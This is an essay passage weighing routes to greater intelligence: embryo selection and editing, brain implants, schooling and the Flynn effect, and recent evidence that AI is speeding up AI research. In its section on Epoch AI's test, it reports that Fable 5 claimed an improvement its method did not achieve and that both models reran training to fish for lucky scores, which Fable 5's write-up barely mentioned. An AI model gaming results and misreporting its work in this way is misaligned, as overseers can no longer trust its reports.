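The article concedes that IQ has no clear meaning at 1,000. A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes every variant still helps as much when thousands of others have already changed. Suppose instead that someone who is x genetic standard deviations above average gains 15x − 0.5x² IQ points. At two standard deviations the gain is 28 points, compared with 30 on a straight line, a difference that researchers could easily miss in data from ordinary people. But the gain peaks at about 112 points at 15 standard deviations and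 falls back to zero at 30.

The chickens show that such a peak can be a long way off. But breeders could measure the birds in every generation and stop breeding from any that did badly, and iterated embryo selection would skip that step. Fast-growing broilers often have leg and heart problems, even though breeders could see these developing.

Genes with several roles could cause similar trouble in people. Among more than 5,000 American children, those with higher scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of attention deficit and psychosis, and did not have more autistic traits. This is fairly reassuring about serious side effects from a gain of 7 points, but it is weak evidence about a gain of 100, which is outside the range observed so far.

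American Mensa's *Pick Your Brain* mentions a possible gain of 300 IQ points from iterated selection. In Shulman and Bostrom's table, 300 is an upper limit on the gain from optimising all the relevant genetic variants, and they expected diminishing returns before reaching it. A much smaller gain could still produce people more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

### Editing genes

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain doesn't depend on having many embryos to choose from. It could also introduce variants that neither parent carries, or repair harmful mutations. Gwern began an analysis of this approach in *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016), but now calls the analysis obsolete and recommends a 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues. That paper is mainly about editing many variants at once to prevent disease.

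To raise intelligence, gene editing has to change the variants that affect it, and researchers have identified very few of these. Selection can instead rely on a variant that has no effect itself but lies close to one that does, because siblings usually inherit the two together. Editing the variant that has no effect would not change intelligence.

The number of edits is another difficulty. If a typical edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 correct edits. If only one guess in five were correct, it would take 250. If each edit also had a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm, an embryo would have a 61 percent chance of avoiding serious harm with 50 edits, but only an 8 percent chance with 250.

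The one well-known attempt to produce babies from edited embryos was by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The edits were not the ones he had intended and did not reach all of the twins' cells. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries forbid pregnancies from edited embryos. British law restricts even embryo screening to serious diseases, as Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported in 2019.

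In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) argues that embryo editing shortens the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution. People would no longer have to wait for natural selection to respond to a new way of life. But they would still have to wait for edited children to grow up, and it would be unethical to edit a second generation before anyone knew how the first had turned out.

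Cloning and whole-genome synthesis are more distant methods. Cloning a very able person would not require knowing which genes matter, but it could not improve on the genes of the best available donor. Building a whole genome from chemicals would not have that limit, but it would require knowing what DNA sequence to write. Gwern's rough estimate of the cost of building one was $30 million to $1 billion.

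### Brain implants

Engineers can test an implant on an adult and replace it when they have a better one, so they could improve implants without waiting for a child to grow up. Most experimental brain–computer interfaces record the activity of neurons so that paralysed people can communicate or control a machine. In 2021, Willett and colleagues reported that a paralysed man could write 90 characters a minute by imagining hand movements. Two years later, a system that decoded attempted speech reached 62 words a minute, but got about a quarter of them wrong. In 2024, Card and colleagues reported a slower system that got 97.5 percent of words right.

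Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first user could control a cursor at about 8 bits a second. By September 2025, 12 people had its device. At one bit per character, the handwriting system reached 1.5 bits a second and the faster speech system about six. All three rates are below the ten or so bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for healthy people. Electrodes can carry more. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported over 200 bits a second in a test that decoded sounds from the brain activity of sheep.

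These devices can transform the life of someone who cannot speak, but they restore communication without improving thought. For a healthy person, faster output would save little time. Suppose a novelist types 60 words a minute and produces 1,000 words in an eight-hour day. She types for about 17 minutes and spends the rest of the day deciding what to write, so an implant that wrote down her sentences instantly would save less than 4 percent of her time.

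An implant that improved memory would come closer to improving thought. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns of activity in the hippocampus while epilepsy patients successfully memorised pictures, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. The patients' memory improved by about a third. The study was small, and people with epilepsy often have memory problems, so the stimulation may again have repaired a deficit rather than enhanced normal memory. No trial has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning.

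The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in 2014 that implants would lead to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of his book *Superintelligence*, lists his reasons: surgery is risky, eyes and ears already bring in information very well, and the brain's slowest steps probably lie elsewhere. He also thought it infeasible to copy knowledge directly between brains, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

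The last point is weaker than it was, because speech implants now use machine learning to adapt to each user's brain. But the software learns by comparing brain activity with words that researchers know the user is trying to say, and they have nothing equivalent to compare it with when the user has a half-formed idea.

Implants are probably the most extendible of these methods, since engineers can keep adding electrodes and improving software. But in 2011, Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from 1,000 neurons to all 86 billion in the human brain would take about 185 years, though a useful device might need to record far fewer neurons.

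An implant could also let a person hand parts of a problem to a computer, as people already do more slowly with a phone. The pair would then improve whenever the computer did. But if half the working time went on steps in the person's brain, even an infinitely fast computer would only double the pair's speed. To go further, the person would have to give the computer more of the thinking, and the gains would then come mainly from improving the computer.

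## Repeated improvement observed in human culture and AI research

People have moved parts of their thinking outside the brain since they began to write, about 5,000 years ago. Someone who writes down every step of a 300-step argument doesn't have to remember the steps and can go back to look for mistakes. Better numerals help too. Multiplying XLVII by XXIII on paper is so awkward that the Romans used a counting board instead. A ten-year-old whose brain is no better than a Roman's can multiply the same numbers, written as 47 and 23, using the times tables and a rule about columns.

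Such tools also help people invent the next ones. In 1614, John Napier published tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Johannes Kepler used logarithms to calculate tables of the planets' positions, and the accuracy of his tables helped persuade astronomers that planets move in ellipses. Printed tables often contained mistakes, so in the 1820s Charles Babbage began to build a machine to calculate and print them automatically. Engineers now use computers to design better computers.

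Tools and methods have improved recursively, but the brains that use them have hardly changed. At the average rate found in the ancient DNA study, the genetic score for intelligence would have risen by only about 0.03 standard deviations since Napier's time.

For most of history, the process sped up. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer showed that the world's population had usually grown faster the larger it was. Larger populations produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. So few regions can't prove much, but the pattern suggests that the feedback worked by adding minds, not by improving them. The feedback weakened when richer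 people began to have fewer children, and population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

### Rising and falling test scores

Human minds seemed to improve in the twentieth century. In a 2015 meta-analysis of nearly four million people in 31 countries, Pietschnig and Voracek found that IQ, measured against fixed norms, had risen by about 2.8 points a decade since 1909. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s.

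After a rise of 30 points, a score of 145 on the old norms is only one standard deviation above average, instead of three. If the whole rise were a gain in general ability, about one person in six would now reach a level that only one in 740 used to reach. Flynn argued in 1987 that gains of this size should have caused a cultural renaissance, and that nobody had noticed one.

The gains also varied greatly between tests. From 1947 to 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions about what two things have in common, but only about two on arithmetic. Flynn argued that people had learned to think in abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child is more likely to say that both are mammals, which earns full marks. Better nutrition and fewer childhood infections probably contributed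 as well, but they prevent impairment rather than enhance healthy brains.

The rise in intelligence test scores has since stopped or reversed in several countries. In Norway, the average score of military conscripts peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell. Bratsberg and Rogeberg showed in 2018 that both the rise and the fall also appear among brothers from the same families, so the main cause of either can't be immigration or a change in which families have the most children.

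Dworak, Revelle and Condon studied about 394,000 US adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on most kinds of reasoning problem but rose on problems that involved rotating shapes. This evidence is weaker than the Norwegian data because the kinds of people who chose to take the test may have changed over the years. Still, if higher scores were enough to cause further increases, scores should not have stopped rising anywhere.

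### What a year of school adds

Schooling explains part of the Flynn effect. Schooling's effect on intelligence is difficult to measure because more intelligent people tend to stay in school longer. In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined studies that deal with this problem in three ways and together cover more than 600,000 people.

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| People with equal scores earlier in life who then had more or less schooling | 1.2 |
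| People who went to school before and after a change in the leaving age | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The last figure may be the highest because those children were still at school when they took the tests. Some of the benefit remained in old age. Even one or two points a year is impressive compared with the results of the training and stimulation trials, since most people spend at least ten years at school.

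It is less clear that schooling raises general ability (g). Ritchie, Bates and Deary analysed the scores of about 1,100 Scots who took tests at 11 and again at around 70. The scores best fitted a model in which schooling improved particular skills, such as memory or verbal reasoning, but did not raise g.

Schools also train the next generation of teachers, so their gains could compound, but there is little sign of this. American 17-year-olds scored almost the same in reading in 2012 as in 1971, although younger pupils improved. A country can add years of schooling instead, but each extra year delays the start of people's working lives.

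### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that most human intelligence lies in our civilisation, in its books, tools and institutions, and that no brain working alone could design a better one. Civilisation does improve itself, and science is the clearest case because discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. But Chollet thought scientific progress was only linear. He suggested that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years.

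Chollet argued that progress has been roughly linear because obstacles grow along with knowledge. The remaining problems are harder, larger fields are more difficult to coordinate, and new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. He expected AI to meet the same obstacles and progress to continue at that pace.

Whether progress has been linear depends on the measure. The highest life expectancy of any country rose almost linearly from 1840 to 2000, by about two and a half years a decade. Economic output per person in the United States grew exponentially over much of the same period, by about 2 percent a year. Progress in physics has no unit of measurement. Chollet's argument does not depend on growth being exactly linear, however. The rates for life expectancy and output did not rise as the number of researchers grew enormously, which supports his view that the obstacles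 are real.

In 2013, Yudkowsky had already answered arguments from history by arguing that the human brain, which made the improvements, was never itself improved. On this view, the history of science shows what nearly constant brains can do with better and better tools, and a mind that could improve itself might do much more.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also disputes that a mind must depend on an inherited culture. Chollet had pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that children have always grown up among other people, so natural selection hadn't favored an ability to develop without them. An engineer might still build a mind with that ability, just as engineers build with steel although no animal has steel bones.

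His main example is the board game Go, which human masters had developed over many centuries. The program AlphaGo began with a database of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself, and became far better than any human within three days.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can replace a long cultural tradition in one field. But it is weak evidence that a machine could do the same in research, because Go has fixed rules and a definite winner. A program can play millions of games and learn from every result, while a scientist may wait months for the result of one experiment. AlphaGo Zero also did not redesign its own learning method, and Yudkowsky did not present it as an example of recursive improvement.

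A scientist with ten years of schooling and a computer is better at making improvements than one without them, so the claim that people never improved the improver is right only about the biology of the brain. Education and computers sped up some parts of the work, but people still had to come up with ideas and judge the results with the same brains as before. By Amdahl's law, those unimproved parts would limit how much the whole process could speed up. If Yudkowsky is right, progress should speed up once something improves those parts too.

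### AI as part of its own improver

AI research is a test of that prediction, because AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. In *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, Liu, Feng and colleagues use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to a system. If a programmer makes a chess program slightly better every month, the program improves repeatedly, but the improver is still the same programmer. Liu and colleagues warn that a series of better and better AI systems does not show that the improver has improved, because a fixed procedure could have produced all of them.

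In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a programming system based on its Gemini models, had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini and shortened the training by 1 percent. Gemini had therefore helped to make its own successor, if only slightly, so the claim in December 2025 that no such loop existed in AI was too strong. Since the AlphaEvolve announcement, researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps people do research, whether it has sped up progress as a whole, and whether the gains compound.

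### How much AI helps researchers

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. By February 2026, METR thought that newer models probably did speed programmers up, but its experiment had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026).

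A later design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

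This is good evidence that a better model makes people faster at this kind of task. But the pilot used a single task, on which success can be measured by speed. It did not test whether Fable 5 helps people choose a worthwhile project or understand a confusing result.

OpenAI has studied the work its researchers give to AI agents, which can write code and run experiments without step-by-step instructions. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the programming for inference, which means running a finished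 model.

OpenAI had explained its methods two months earlier in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier read the records of agents' work, judged whether each task succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have taken. The analysis excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

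These success rates come from tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The rates could rise without any improvement in the agent if researchers learned which tasks suit it, or understate its improvement if they began handing over harder tasks.

A doubled success rate also doesn't double the pace of research. Suppose half of a researcher's week consists of two-to-four-hour tasks, she gives all of them to an agent, and checking the results takes no time. At a success rate of 46 percent, she saves 23 percent of her week and works 1.3 times as fast as she would without the agent. At March's rate of 23 percent, she works 1.13 times as fast. Doubling the success rate therefore makes her about 15 percent faster.

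### Research without people

If AI could do all the research, people would no longer slow it down. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can do such research, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to each invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes, which human researchers had published too recently for either model to know about.

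GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count, but 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them. Because of these problems, a person would have had to check all of the models' work.

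Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, yet neither fully matched it. Evidently, they found it difficult to carry out a good idea as well as to have one.

Epoch AI compared the models with a human project that produced a publishable method, which most projects do not, so the test does not show that AI is 15 percent as good as a human researcher. A fairer comparison would include people who start from nothing with the same budget. The test also covered only one invention and did not measure how much the models could achieve with a person correcting them.

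### Whether AI progress is faster

AI that can't do research alone could still speed up a company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is the main reason. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

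METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, using an index that combines the results of many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

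METR had further evidence that it considered more informative, but Anthropic removed most of this evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare with. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length before answering.

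METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not explain the change. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a model in which

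progress = labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

For example, if AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its computing power, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast.

A similar formula can lead to a much more dramatic conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Better algorithms are only one source of better models, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms two to three times as fast. If computing power doesn't grow faster than before, this takes four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup. Cotra thinks it may now take about ten times as much, because faster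 progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which seems to agree. But people's impressions were badly wrong in METR's 2025 experiment. METR (May 2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and such answers are hard to calibrate. If computing power for experiments grew as fast as effective labour, as Tadepalli suggests, Cotra's formula would require only two to three times as much labour, instead of four to nine times.

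### Whether the gains compound

METR's estimate is good evidence that recent rounds of improvement at one company were faster than earlier ones, and fairly good evidence that AI helped. Nobody has shown that the gains compound, meaning that each better model speeds up research enough to make the next round faster still. The table shows three ways progress could continue after its pace doubles, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

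| What happens to the pace | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles, then loses half of the extra speed each year | 2 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| It doubles once and stays there | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| It doubles every year | 2 | 6 | 14 |

All three cases look the same after one year, and the available data cover about a year of faster progress, so we can't tell from them which case is real.

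Cotra argues that even if the pace of progress doubled and then stayed constant, AI's help would have to be growing. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so without faster growth in staff or computing power, each new model would have to help more than the last to maintain the pace. This is a good argument if computing power for experiments did not grow faster. If it did, money may have sustained the pace, and the loop would slow when spending slowed.

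There are some signs of continuing acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three recent estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic, which rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.7 and now about 1.9. This rise is consistent with compounding, but the latest increase came from adding new, unreleased models to the data, and the estimates overlap, so they do not represent three separate rounds of improvement. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed its analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

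Anthropic has a formal threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, which it can meet by either observing or expecting a doubled pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for faster progress, while Cotra thought METR's findings showed it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

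An experiment could distinguish compounding from a single speed-up. Two equally able teams with the same computing power would work on improving the same model. One would always use its newest version of the model as an assistant, while the other would keep the original assistant throughout. Suppose the team with the original assistant took six months for the first round of improvement and seven for the next, because the problems got harder. If the other team took five months and then four, its better assistants would have more than made up for the harder problems. If it took five months and then six, AI would still be helping, but not enough to make each round faster than the last.
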